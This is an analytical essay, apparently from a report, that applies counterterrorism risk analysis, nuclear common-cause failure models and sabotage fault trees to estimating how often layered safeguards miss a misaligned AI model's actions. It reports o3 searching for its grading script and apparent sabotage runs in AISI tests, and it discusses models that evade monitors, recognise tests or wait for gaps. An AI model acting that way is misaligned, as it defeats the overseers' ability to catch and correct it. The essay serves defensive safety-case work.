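Research matters to the defender only if it can change the attacker's choice. Suppose it could only revise the 0.6 for B to 0.8 or 0.4, and the 0.3 for A to 0.35 or 0.25. The attacker would still choose B, because B's lowest value, 0.4, is higher than A's highest, 0.35. Defending B alone would therefore be right whatever the research found.

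The attacker might also be able to research both targets. Brown and Cox assume that he then attacks A if both attacks would work, and attacks nothing if neither would. He therefore attacks A with probability 0.3 and B with probability $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. The table gives the expected deaths in each case, calculated from their figures.

| What the attacker can research | Chance of attack on A, on B | Defend A heavily | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
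|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither target | 0, 1 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Target B | 0.4, 0.6 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both targets | 0.3, 0.42 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of an attack on A may therefore be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, and all three values are consistent with what the defender knows. (One sentence of the paper gives 1 instead of 0, but the pairs of probabilities it lists contain 0.) Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an uncertainty set. They recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender finds each option's largest expected loss over the whole set and picks the option for which this loss is smallest. In the table, the largest expected losses are 612,000, 342,000 and 144,000, so the defender protects both targets lightly. If the attacker turns out to have no means of research, this cautious choice adds 60,000 expected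 deaths.

Someone who follows Ezell and colleagues could respond by giving the attacker's knowledge a probability too. If $q$ is the probability that the attacker can research B, and only the first two rows of the table are considered, defending B alone leads to $60{,}000 + 120{,}000q$ expected deaths and defending both leads to $120{,}000 + 24{,}000q$. The two are equal at $q = 0.625$, and defending B alone is better below that. This is an ordinary calculation with subjective probabilities, and the two-target example doesn't rule it out. Brown and Cox say that an analyst can model the attacker's future information, and object only to leaving it out.

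Brown and Cox doubt that anyone could supply a trustworthy $q$. When Ezell and Collins objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and pointed to the elite attackers, whose existence the defender never suspected. They also cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert political judgement. By their summary, it found that forecasts of what other nations and leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. That is a harsh verdict on forecasting in general, since Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified people who predicted world events much better than chance.

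Their other piece of evidence is more relevant to AI. Ezell and Collins had mentioned a US military system for predicting crises, which aimed at 80 per cent accuracy. An evaluation of that system found that a naive model could nearly reach the target by predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Such a model misses every new conflict. A daily forecast that an AI model with a clean record will not attempt harm would score similarly well until the first attempt.

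An attacker who attacks less often can still do more harm. In Brown and Cox's figures, an attacker who can research both targets stays at home 28 per cent of the time because he finds that neither attack would work. But with no defences in place, the expected toll is 720,000 deaths if he can research both targets and 600,000 if he can research neither, because research keeps him from wasting his one attack on a target that would have held. These figures do not support Brown and Cox's conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both targets, which they base on the chance that he will stay at home.

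### Letting the attacker maximise

The National Research Council had wanted attack probabilities to be an output of the analysis, and its committee proposed ways of doing this in its report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The simplest is to keep the department's tree but replace each probability for a terrorist's decision with a decision node, where the analyst assumes that the terrorist takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. The analyst still uses probabilities for chance events. To justify the assumption, the committee cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that the group wanted to maximise the damage that the United States wanted to minimise.

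Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, developed a model of this kind with three steps. The defender invests in defences, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender responds to the attack. The analyst solves it backwards. For each possible defence $d$, the analyst finds the attack $a$ that does the most expected damage, and then chooses the defence for which that damage is smallest:

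$$\min_{d}\;\max_{a}\; E[\text{damage} \mid d, a].$$

The best defence in Brown and Cox's two-target example depends on the attacker's aim. Their attacker cares only about success, so defences that reduce deaths but not his chance of success don't influence him. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would respond to these defences. If the defender protects B heavily, attacking B would kill 60,000 people in expectation and attacking A would kill 300,000, so he attacks A. If the defender protects both lightly, he attacks B and kills 120,000 in expectation. Against this attacker, protecting both is the better choice even if he can do no research.

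*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix by Brown, Carlyle and Wood to the Council's report, gives a fuller example with three possible attacks and six packages of defences at various costs. With a budget of 3 units, the best package leaves the defender facing expected damage of 6, 8 or 7, depending on the attack. After the attack the defender can take two kinds of emergency measure, but must commit to them without knowing exactly which attack is under way. One kind reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 each, and the other reduces the damage from the second attack by 2. If the defender puts a share $y$ of the effort into the first kind and the rest into the other, the remaining damage is 6 from the first attack, $6 + y$ from the second and $7 - y$ from the third. The largest remaining damage is smallest at $y = 0.5$, where the second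 and third attacks both do damage of 6.5.

The inputs were the damage each attack would do against each defence and the effect of each emergency measure, so the defender never had to estimate which attack was most likely. The calculation shows that the attacker's best reply is to choose the second and third attacks with equal probability, the kind of output the Council's committee had asked for. Brown and colleagues add that intelligence agencies can use the attacker's best options to decide where to look for warning signs.

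The committee called this approach very conservative, since the defender plans for the worst attack, but the defender does not need to know exactly what the attacker wants. If the attacker is after something else, he will do no more damage than the calculated maximum, provided that the analyst has listed every attack and estimated the damage correctly. However, the method may lead the defender to spend heavily on an attack that no actual group would choose. It also assumes that somebody attacks, so it can predict where an attack will fall but not whether one will happen.

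### Where the judgement enters

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and several combinations of them to the problem of whether to screen shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that directly estimating the probabilities of an attacker's choices is complex, particularly because the attacker adapts to the defences. Models that include the attacker's decision break this estimate into smaller ones and show how the risk shifts as the defences change.

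One of these methods, adversarial risk analysis, comes close to reconciling the two sides. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, by Banks, Gallego and colleagues, describes an analyst who has beliefs about the opponent's aims, capabilities and probabilities, and about how strategically the opponent thinks. The analyst solves the opponent's decision problem with a probability distribution over everything unknown, which gives a distribution over the opponent's actions. Unlike standard game theory, adversarial risk analysis does not assume that certain facts are common knowledge between the players, as *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* points out.

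With this method, the probability of an attack on each target depends on the defences, even when the defender's beliefs about the attacker stay the same. For the two targets, suppose the attacker has no means of research, and the defender thinks it 70 per cent likely that he wants only to succeed and 30 per cent likely that he wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protects B heavily, the probability of an attack on A is 0.3, because an attacker who wants to maximise deaths will attack A. If the defender protects both lightly, that probability is 0, because either kind of attacker prefers B. The expected deaths are 132,000 if B is heavily protected and 120,000 if both are lightly protected, so protecting both is slightly better.

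An expert who gave a single probability for an attack on A would be wrong about at least one of these defences. So Ezell and colleagues were right that a choice can have a probability, and the Council's committee was right that the probability has to be recalculated for each defence. The remaining dispute is over how far anyone can trust the 70 and 30 per cent figures. Breaking a judgement into smaller ones helps only if people make the smaller ones more accurately.

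### What these methods would need to know about an AI model

All of these methods need information about the attacker's aims, which is the hardest input to supply for an AI model. Developers have no captured manual that describes them. A model's aims come from its training, so a new model may have different aims from its predecessor. The unwanted behaviour that developers have reported so far mostly resembles an effort to finish a task or please a grader, like o3's search for its grading script, rather than an effort to do as much damage as possible. If a developer assumed that its model would try to maximise damage, it would get an upper limit on the harm from the attacks it had listed, but it would probably overspend on safeguards against some of them.

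Maximisation also requires the attacker to be consistent, and models often are not. For example, Claude Mythos 5 continued the apparent sabotage in only 13.6 per cent of its runs in AISI's tests. An attacker that always took its best option would be unlikely to vary like this unless it judged that circumstances differed between runs. Adversarial risk analysis can accommodate this inconsistency because it allows the analyst to be uncertain about how the opponent reasons, but someone still has to describe that uncertainty.

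On the other hand, the 13.6 per cent is the observed frequency of a choice. A developer can place the same model in the same situation more than a thousand times and count what it does, which no government could do with a terrorist. The developer can also vary what the model is told about the safeguards and see whether its behaviour changes. The position of Ezell and colleagues therefore has better support for AI models than it had in counterterrorism. The support is weakest for the adversary that matters most, a model that recognises tests or waits for a gap in the safeguards, because it may never attack during tests.

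Developers also have some control over what their adversary knows, unlike Brown and Cox's defender, who cannot prevent the attacker from researching target B. A company can keep descriptions of its monitor away from the model, restrict the files it can open, and check its logs for probing. This could narrow the uncertainty set, perhaps enough to exclude a model that knows the state of every safeguard. But the company cannot remove what the model learnt in training, and a model can reason about likely safeguards without leaving anything in a log.

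Brown and Cox add that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by revealing credible information about its countermeasures. Such information would not affect a storm or a pump. A developer could likewise tell a model that it is being monitored. But good behaviour under a warning, like good behaviour in a test the model recognises, is weak evidence of how the model would behave without one.

Sometimes the developer can choose well while knowing very little about the adversary, as in the earlier choice of a fourth safeguard. Suppose each of the three existing safeguards misses 10 per cent of ordinary errors and 90 per cent of deliberate attempts, and the fourth can be either another of the same kind or a crude limit that misses half of all harmful actions.

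| Joint miss rate with | Ordinary errors | Deliberate attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth similar safeguard | 0.0001 | 0.66 |
| A crude limit | 0.0005 | 0.36 |

A developer who applied robust optimisation would buy the crude limit because its worst result is better. One who preferred probabilities would compare the averages and buy the crude limit if more than about one in 730 harmful attempts were deliberate. This developer need not know the share precisely, only whether it is above that threshold. Brown and Cox make the same point about research that cannot change the attacker's choice, and here it applies to the defender's.

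A safety case usually has to claim more than that one design is better than another. With the crude limit in place, the joint miss rate is about 0.004 if 1 per cent of the harmful attempts are deliberate and 0.037 if 10 per cent are. The same safeguard is the right choice in both cases, but it would meet a regulator's maximum miss rate of 0.01 only in the first. To claim that the safeguard meets such a maximum, the developer must either defend an estimate of the share of harmful attempts that are deliberate or plan for an adversary whose attempts are all deliberate.

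Even a perfect prediction of the adversary's choices would not supply the chance that each attack would succeed, which every method in the dispute needs as an input. Brown and Cox assume chances of 0.3 and 0.6. When an AI model faces several safeguards, this chance is their joint miss rate, the probability that they all miss the kind of action it has chosen. The table above assumes that the safeguards miss deliberate attempts independently. If they tend to miss the same attempts, both figures in the right-hand column could be too low, and learning more about the model's aims would not correct them.

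## The case for common-cause failure models

Nuclear engineers do not assume that redundant equipment fails independently. A second pump adds no protection against a cause that stops both. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), a study of US plants for the NRC, describes common-cause failures as significant contributors to the loss of safety systems. An AI developer who wants to correct the figure of 0.001 could therefore keep the fault tree and use the methods for modeling common-cause failures that engineers have used for more than thirty years.

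The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (NUREG/CR-4780, 1988) gave analysts a framework for handling common-cause failures. The International Atomic Energy Agency published *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* in 1992, and the NRC issued guidelines on the models, NUREG/CR-5485, in 1998. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that assessments of nuclear plants still rely mainly on two of these models, the multiple Greek letter and alpha factor models.

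### Causes and coupling factors

A cause disables several components only if something connects them. Engineers therefore look for both the root cause of a failure and the coupling factor that exposes other components to it. If damp air corrodes two relays, the dampness is the root cause and the room they share is the coupling factor. Moving one relay to another building would leave the dampness in place but limit the damage to the other.

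The analyst first sorts components into groups that, as NUREG/CR-5485 describes them, have a high potential to fail from the same cause. The components in a group are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The analyst then identifies what the members of each group have in common. The NRC's database of plant failures sorts these shared features, called coupling factors, into five kinds, which apply fairly easily to AI safeguards. The examples here are illustrations, not cases from the database.

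| Coupling factor | Two pumps | Two AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Both have the same design flaw | Both monitors use the same language model |
| Hardware | Both contain bearings from one bad batch | Both use the same faulty software library |
| Environment | Both stand in a room that floods | Both read the same incomplete log |
| Maintenance | One crew miscalibrates both | One engineer sets both alarm thresholds too high |
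| Operation | Operators follow the same wrong procedure | One tired reviewer handles both sets of alarms |

Ma and Kvarfordt found that design was the most frequent coupling factor in US plants between 1997 and 2020, followed by maintenance. Among complete failures, in which every member of a group failed at the same time, environment was the most frequent from 2006 on.

### The beta factor and its successors

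The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its redundant partners. If each component fails with probability $q$, it fails on its own with probability $(1-\beta)q$, and a shared cause disables the whole group with probability $\beta q$. The analyst adds the shared cause to the fault tree as a basic event of its own. The pumping system whose tree was $T = C + A\cdot B$ then has

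$$T = C + K + A'\cdot B',$$

where $K$ is a shared cause that stops both pumps, and $A'$ and $B'$ are the failures that each pump suffers alone.

The NRC's current β for pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start is 0.0108. If each pump fails once in a thousand demands, the common-cause failure $K$ has a probability of $1.08 \times 10^{-5}$, about eleven times the $10^{-6}$ for two independent failures. In the beta factor model, adding a third pump reduces the pumps' contribution to the top event by only 8 per cent, because $K$ stops all three. If failures were independent, it would reduce that contribution a thousandfold.

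Assuming that a shared cause disables every component is too pessimistic, since such a cause may stop two pumps and spare the third. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each additional component. In a group of three, β is the probability that the cause of one component's failure also disables at least one other, and γ is the probability that it disables all three, given that it disables at least two. One cause disables all three with probability $\beta\gamma q$, and only a particular pair with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(1-\gamma)q$, where the half appears because each component belongs to two pairs. For groups of three pumps, the NRC's values are 0.0106 for β and 0.48 for γ. The chance of losing all three is then about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so adding the third pump more than halves the pumps' contribution.

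The alpha factor model starts from counts of events. If $n_k$ is the number of failure events in which exactly $k$ members of a group of $m$ failed from the same cause, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}.$$

Suppose plants record 100 failure events in groups of three pumps. One pump fails in 97 of the events, two pumps fail in 2, and all three fail in 1. The alpha factors $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are then 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. In the NRC's tables, β for a group of three equals $\alpha_2 + \alpha_3$, which is 0.03, and γ equals $\alpha_3 / (\alpha_2 + \alpha_3)$, which is one third. Analysts like the alpha factors because they can calculate them directly from event records.

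### What plant records show

The records are good by the standards of AI safety. For motor-driven pumps that failed to start between 2006 and 2020, Ma and Kvarfordt had data on about 340 independent failures and four common-cause events. They adjusted these counts to represent pairs of pumps, which left about 1.35 shared failures in 146.3 events, a ratio of 0.0092. The counts are fractional because many events are ambiguous. An event in which three components were degraded but still working might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure.

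They then combined the counts with a prior, an estimate from industry-wide data for 1997 to 2015, which has the weight of 0.47 shared failures in 22.9 events. The result is

$$\frac{1.35 + 0.47}{146.3 + 22.9} \approx 0.0108,$$

with a 90 per cent interval from 0.0017 to 0.026. Estimates for other equipment are of similar size.

| Failure | Common-cause events, 2006–2020 | β, group of two | β, group of three | γ, group of three |
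|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator does not start | 1 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.37 |
| Motor-driven pump does not start | 4 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.48 |
| Diesel generator stops running | 3 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.24 |
| All equipment, failures counted per hour | 55 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.40 |
| No data, prior only | 0 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.25 |

The highest value is 0.15, for extreme conditions clogging a pair of the moving screens that strain debris from cooling water. No type of equipment other than screens and strainers exceeds 0.05.

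Engineers have also reduced the number of common-cause failures. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues see this decline as a problem for their method because future estimates will be based on fewer failures.

### The beta factor applied to three safeguards

For the AI model, the analyst adds a basic event $K$, "one cause makes all three safeguards miss", and splits off the misses that each safeguard makes alone. With a miss rate $q = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the joint miss rate is

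$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^3 = 0.01 + 0.000729 = 0.0107,$$

about eleven times the independent figure. A β of 0.1 is high for nuclear equipment, but even the generic nuclear value of 0.02 would nearly triple the joint miss rate, to 0.0029.

The tree also improves because it now has a two-member minimal cut set, the attempt and $K$, which an analyst who kept only small cut sets would keep. As in the mixture, a fourth safeguard of the same kind adds little, reducing the joint miss rate only from 0.0107 to 0.0101.

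An analyst can use a common-cause failure model without identifying the shared cause. In nuclear practice, $K$ stands for all the shared causes that the tree does not show separately. This suits AI safeguards because nobody has a complete list of their shared weaknesses.

With one parameter, β, the beta factor model can reproduce much of the damage that an adversary does. In the earlier mixture of 99 per cent ordinary errors and 1 per cent deliberate attempts, the joint miss rate was 0.0081, which the beta factor model matches when β is about 0.073. The conditional probabilities are also close. If testing misses an action, the monitor also misses it with probability 0.16 in the beta factor model and 0.165 in the mixture. If both miss it, the access restriction also fails with probability 0.51 in the beta factor model and 0.49 in the mixture. A developer with a good estimate of β would therefore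 have a decent description of the safeguards as long as the mixture stayed the same.

### When the share of deliberate attempts changes

The mix of ordinary errors and deliberate attempts can change as soon as a developer releases a new model or a model learns more about its safeguards, whereas a plant's mix of damp rooms, faulty parts and careless repairs changes slowly. The next table keeps the mixture's miss rates at 0.0919 for ordinary errors and 0.9 for deliberate attempts, and varies only the share of attempts that are deliberate.

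| Deliberate share | Miss rate of each safeguard | Joint miss rate | β = 0.073, miss rate still taken as 0.1 | β = 0.073, miss rate measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 | 0.0008 | 0.0081 | 0.0073 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.074 | 0.0081 | 0.017 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.0081 | 0.65 |

If the deliberate share rises to 10 per cent, the joint miss rate rises to about 0.074, nine times what the common-cause model predicts. Remeasuring each safeguard's miss rate raises the prediction to 0.017, less than a quarter of the true rate. To match the true rate, the analyst would also have to raise β to about 0.42.

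Raising β alone cannot correct the estimate once more than about 14 per cent of attempts are deliberate, because the true joint miss rate is then above 0.1. With each safeguard's miss rate held at 0.1, the estimated joint miss rate is at most 0.1, even if β is 1 and every miss comes from the shared cause. The same limit applies to any model of dependence, since three safeguards can't all miss an action more often than any one of them does.

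The beta factor links failures together but leaves each component's failure rate unchanged, whereas an adversary raises that rate. When every attempt is deliberate, the safeguards in this example again miss independently, each with a miss rate of 0.9, so the correct β is 0 but the joint miss rate is 0.73. A developer who set β to 1, taking credit for only one safeguard, would claim a joint miss rate of 0.1. The developer would think this very cautious, but it would be too low by a factor of seven.

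A newer nuclear model seems to avoid this problem. Ma and colleagues describe causal alpha factors, which analysts estimate separately for five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. For a pair of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the general $\alpha_2$ is 0.0107, but it is 0.0347 for failures with environmental causes. An AI developer could add deliberate evasion as a sixth group. In the running example, when at least one safeguard misses an action, all three miss it 73 per cent of the time if the action is deliberate and 0.3 per cent of the time if it is an ordinary error.

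These fractions are accurate, but they apply to failures that have already happened. To turn them into a joint miss rate, the developer needs to know how often attempts are deliberate and how often each safeguard misses a deliberate attempt. With those two numbers, the developer could do the mixture calculation directly.

### A cause without an event record

The NRC's records cannot supply an alpha factor for deliberate acts because its database has no code for sabotage. The human causes it lists are accidental actions, poor maintenance, failures to follow a procedure and inadequate procedures.

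An equivalent record for AI would list deliberate attempts by models in use and the safeguards that missed each one. No such record exists, and compiling one would be hard because an attempt that every safeguard missed may leave no trace. The record would also go out of date quickly, because AI developers replace their models far more often than nuclear plants replace pumps. Even for nuclear plants, the NRC's analysts use a 15-year window, and in earlier updates they repeatedly dropped older data because the frequency of common-cause events had fallen so much.

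Developers can produce some data on joint failures, as Anthropic does when it instructs models to complete harmful side tasks under a monitor. If they ran three safeguards together on 1,000 such attempts, and each safeguard missed a tenth of them independently, they would expect about one joint miss. Several dozen joint misses would be strong evidence against independence. This is a much better experiment than a nuclear operator could run, and every developer that relies on several safeguards should run it. But it measures dependence only for the attacks that the instructed model tried.

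### Setting β by judgement

Defenders of the method can reply that β doesn't have to come from records, because nuclear estimates also depend heavily on judgement. Analysts decide how badly a component was degraded, whether two failures were close enough in time to count as one event, and how likely it is that they had the same cause. Sometimes there are no failures to estimate from. Only five US plants have two or more steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, and between 2006 and 2020 these pumps had no recorded failures to start, shared or independent, so their β of 0.0205 is simply the prior. Multiplying three miss rates together also involves a judgement, that β is 0, which is almost certainly worse than an informed guess.

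The reply is convincing for weaknesses that safeguards share by accident. If two monitors use the same language model, an expert who sets β at 0.1 or 0.3 will be closer to the truth than one who assumes independence. However, NRC staff have warned that uncertainty about how to group components can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures.

Experts have less evidence for judging β when attempts are deliberate. The nuclear prior is a judgement about pumps, valves and generators that plants have run for decades, and experience can correct it. When Ma and Kvarfordt replaced data from 1991–2005 with data from 1997–2015, the prior for a pair fell from 0.041 to 0.0205. An expert who judged β for a misaligned model would have to guess what share of its attempts are deliberate. In the running example, a guess of 1 per cent leads to a β of 0.073, while a guess of 10 per cent leads to 0.42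 and also raises the miss rate. Experts could defend either guess, and operation without incidents would not show which was wrong if the model was waiting for a gap in the safeguards.

The value the expert has to judge, β, is also not clearly defined for most groups of AI safeguards, because common-cause models usually treat the members of a group as identical and AI safeguards seldom are. Suppose that one safeguard misses 2 per cent of harmful actions and another misses 20 per cent. With a β of 0.1, the shared cause has a probability of 0.002 if calculated from the first safeguard and 0.02 if calculated from the second, but it can have only one probability.

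A β set by judgement is still useful for finding how much dependence between safeguards would invalidate a claim. With three safeguards that each miss a tenth of harmful actions, the joint miss rate stays below 0.01 only if β is less than about 0.093. In the mixture model, it stays below 0.01 only if fewer than about 1.3 per cent of attempts are deliberate. A regulator can ask the developer to justify its claim to be within one of these limits. If the developer uses the β limit, it must also show that each safeguard still misses only a tenth of harmful actions when the model is trying to evade it.

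### What carries over

A developer can look for coupling factors without a value for β, by checking whether each pair of safeguards shares a language model, a log, a set of test cases, a server or an administrator. For an adaptive adversary, the developer also needs to check what the model knows about both safeguards and whether it can reach both, which the nuclear list does not include. A model that has read the instructions of two monitors couples them even if different companies built them and nobody maintains both.

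Engineers then break the coupling, and their two most relevant defences are separation and diversity. Separation keeps one event from reaching two components. For an AI model, this could mean that the monitor reads a log the model cannot write to, and that the credentials for the access restriction are stored where the model has no permissions. Diversity means using different kinds of equipment, so that one flaw is less likely to be present in all of them. Its value for AI safeguards depends on whether different monitors miss different actions, which experiments would need to test. If the model is deliberately trying to evade the monitors, the value of diversity also depends on whether the model can evade each kind.

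Ma and Kvarfordt list maintenance first among the defences against common-cause failures in US plants, but it helps less with AI safeguards. Good maintenance keeps a safeguard working as its designers intended, and an adversarial model may have found a way around the design.

The NRC's response to known faults is also worth copying. When its inspectors find that an operator's error could have affected a group of redundant components, NRC analysts raise the estimated probability of common-cause failure for the group, even if only one component has failed. An AI developer whose monitor has missed a harmful action could likewise treat the other safeguards as suspect until someone has checked them against the same action.

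Nuclear practice also suggests that a misaligned model belongs in the explicit logic of the fault tree. The NRC's database does not count a failure as common-cause if equipment outside the components' boundary caused it, and a model that evades three safeguards is outside all of them. Ma and colleagues discuss a similar case in digital control systems, where one fault can disable several components with different functions. They advise modeling this dependence explicitly in the plant logic instead of covering it with a parameter like β.

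## Trees of deliberate sabotage, without probabilities

Nuclear security analysts have drawn fault trees of sabotage since the 1970s. They start from a plant's safety analysis, keep the logic that connects component failures to an accident, and discard the probabilities. In the resulting sabotage fault tree, the basic events are deliberate acts. The method, called vital area identification, comes mainly from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Analysts use it to find the rooms that a plant must protect to stop saboteurs from causing a release of radioactive material.

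The NRC at first expected plants to treat nearly all safety-related equipment as vital and protect it with extra walls, locks and alarms. In *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification*, Varnado and Ortiz (1979) argued that fault trees could identify the areas that needed this protection. A year later, analysts at Sandia and Los Alamos had analyzed about 30 plants, according to *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Varnado and Haarman, 1980). They had analyzed every US plant by the early 1980s. The NRC commissioned updated guidance when companies began applying to build new reactors, and *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008) set out the method step by step.

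### Turning a safety tree into a sabotage tree

The analyst first lists the sources of radioactive material and the events that could start a release. Most of these events are already in the plant's PRA, because anyone who can reach the equipment can deliberately cause failures that might also happen by accident. The analyst then adds events that the PRA leaves out because they almost never happen by chance, such as the rupture of a sturdy tank.

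The safety tree contains detail that the sabotage tree does not need. A PRA distinguishes a pump that fails to start from one that starts and then stops, because the two have different failure rates. A saboteur does not care which happens, so the analyst merges them into one event, "pump disabled". The analyst also removes maintenance outages and accidental human errors.

Other chance events must be treated as either certain or impossible. An operator's attempt to restart a system, which might succeed nine times out of ten in a safety tree, either always succeeds or always fails in a sabotage tree. Varnado and Whitehead let the analyst assume it succeeds only if, among other conditions, there is enough time, the adversary cannot interfere and staff have trained for it in similar circumstances. The analyst assumes that power from the outside grid is always lost, since an attacker can cut it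 without entering the site.

When the analyst solves the tree, the software must keep every minimal cut set, including the large ones that a probabilistic analysis discards.

The analysis has to classify each area as vital or not vital. Hockert and Beck (2005) point out in *A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities* that knowing the probability that an area is vital would not help the people who design a plant's security.

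### The design basis threat

Without probabilities, the analyst needs another way to exclude far-fetched acts. Hockert and Beck use the design basis threat, an official description of the adversary that a plant's protection must be able to withstand, including any helpers on the staff. They leave out the adversary's means of reaching a location in the plant, such as weapons and tactical training, and keep only what the adversary could do once there, which depends on tools and knowledge of the plant. If the assumed adversary has no means of breaking open a pipe, the analyst deletes the pipe break from the tree.

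The analyst builds the full tree, recording the reasons at each step, and then deletes events. If the regulator later assumes a stronger adversary, the analyst can put the deleted events back without starting again.

Brown and Cox's dispute with Ezell and colleagues was about how likely an adversary is to do something. The design basis threat replaces that question with a decision about which adversary a plant must withstand. The analysis then gives full weight to any act within that adversary's abilities and none to an act even slightly beyond them. This rule is easier to apply than a probability, and a regulator can enforce it, but it still depends on judgement. In *Vital Area Identification for Nuclear Facilities*, Varnado lists the threat among the policy questions that a regulator must settle before the analysis starts, along with how large a release is unacceptable and whether equipment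 might break down during an attack. Hockert and Beck describe such choices as decisions about which risks to accept.

Assumptions about the adversary's knowledge can change what the tree includes. Hockert and Beck thought that an adversary unfamiliar with a plant might not be able to find the right cables. Three years later, Varnado and Whitehead told analysts not to drop cable trays from the tree for that reason. Under their guidance, analysts must assume a nearly fully informed adversary, at least for cables.

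### Two pumps and one switchgear room

The analyst next replaces each act with the places where someone could carry it out. In the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s pumping system, the reactor loses its water if the valve closes or both pumps stop, so $T = C + A\cdot B$. Suppose the pumps are in separate rooms but get power through the same switchgear room.

| Act | Where someone could do it |
|---|---|
| Stop pump A | Pump room 1 ($P_1$) or the switchgear room ($S$) |
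| Stop pump B | Pump room 2 ($P_2$) or the switchgear room ($S$) |
| Close the valve | Valve room ($V$) |

Putting the places into the equation gives

$$T = V + (P_1 + S)\cdot(P_2 + S) = V + S + P_1\cdot P_2.$$

The minimal cut sets of places are the valve room alone, the switchgear room alone, and the two pump rooms together. In the safety tree, the probability of both pumps failing together was $10^{-6}$, a hundredth of the valve's. In the sabotage tree, a visit to the switchgear room stops both pumps, so it is as dangerous as a visit to the valve room.

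The plant must now block every cut set. The analyst finds out how by building the dual tree, which has AND gates in place of OR gates and OR gates in place of AND gates, and in which each letter means that the place is protected:

$$V\cdot S\cdot(P_1 + P_2) = V\cdot S\cdot P_1 + V\cdot S\cdot P_2.$$

Each term is a minimal path set, a smallest set of basic events whose absence prevents the top event. Here the plant can protect the valve room, the switchgear room and either pump room. Each set includes at least one place from every cut set, so an intruder kept out of all its places cannot complete any scenario in the tree.

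The reduction is much greater in a real plant. Varnado and Ortiz report that the several plants they had analysed each had between 20 and 40 vital areas. In three to seven of these, an intruder could cause a release by acting in that area alone. The others mattered only in combinations of two or more, and there were about 50 to 90 such combinations. Mapping acts to places reduced millions of combinations of acts to a list that a person could read.

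The plant may protect any one of the minimal path sets. Varnado and Whitehead suggest choosing by cost, by whether locked doors would slow operators in an emergency, and by the reliability of the equipment inside. If pump A breaks down less often than pump B, for example, the plant has a reason to protect pump room 1.

### How much one protected set is worth

An intruder has to get into only one of three protected rooms, so the rooms don't work as three safeguards in a row. Each place in a minimal path set blocks at least one cut set that no other place in the set blocks; otherwise the plant could stop protecting it. An intruder who gets into any one of these places can therefore complete a scenario using that place and others that the plant has left unprotected.

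Suppose that the protection of each of the three rooms fails independently on 10 per cent of occasions. An intruder who picks one room without knowing the state of its protection succeeds 10 per cent of the time, not 0.1 per cent. An intruder who can see which protection has failed succeeds whenever any of the three has, which is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

of the time. Protecting the second pump room as well reduces this to about 20 per cent, since the intruder would then need both pump rooms to be open, or the valve room or the switchgear room. Hockert and Beck accordingly suggest that a plant consider protecting more areas than the minimum.

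The sabotage tree also still assumes that equipment failures are independent of attacks. Varnado and Whitehead say that analysts need not assume that vital equipment breaks down at the same time as an attack. If the plant has protected only pump room 1 and pump A breaks on its own, an intruder can stop the water from pump room 2, which is unprotected. A breakdown is unlikely to coincide with an attack that comes at a random time, but an adversary who learns about the fault can choose that moment, like the model that waits for a gap.

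Hockert and Beck offer a stricter alternative, in which the analyst assumes that any equipment with a failure probability above a chosen cut-off has already failed. With the earlier figures of one failure in a thousand for each pump and one in ten thousand for the valve, and a cut-off of 0.0005, the analyst would assume that either pump might be broken, but not both. Sabotage in either pump room alone would then be dangerous, so the plant has to protect all four rooms. This rule is safer, but it requires the failure rates that the method was meant to avoid.

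### Criticisms from Sandia and Ohio State

Recent critics of the method include researchers at the laboratory that developed it, some of whom object that it inherits the gaps in the safety analysis. Williams, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a New Approach for Vital Area Identification for Cutting-Edge Nuclear Facilities*, note that the method assumes that the list of events that could start a release is complete. If an event is missing, the equipment and places connected with it are missing too. For example, a safety analysis that considers the loss of water to a steam generator might lead the analyst to mark the turbine building as vital but leave the cooling tower out of the tree, even though an attack there could have the same effect.

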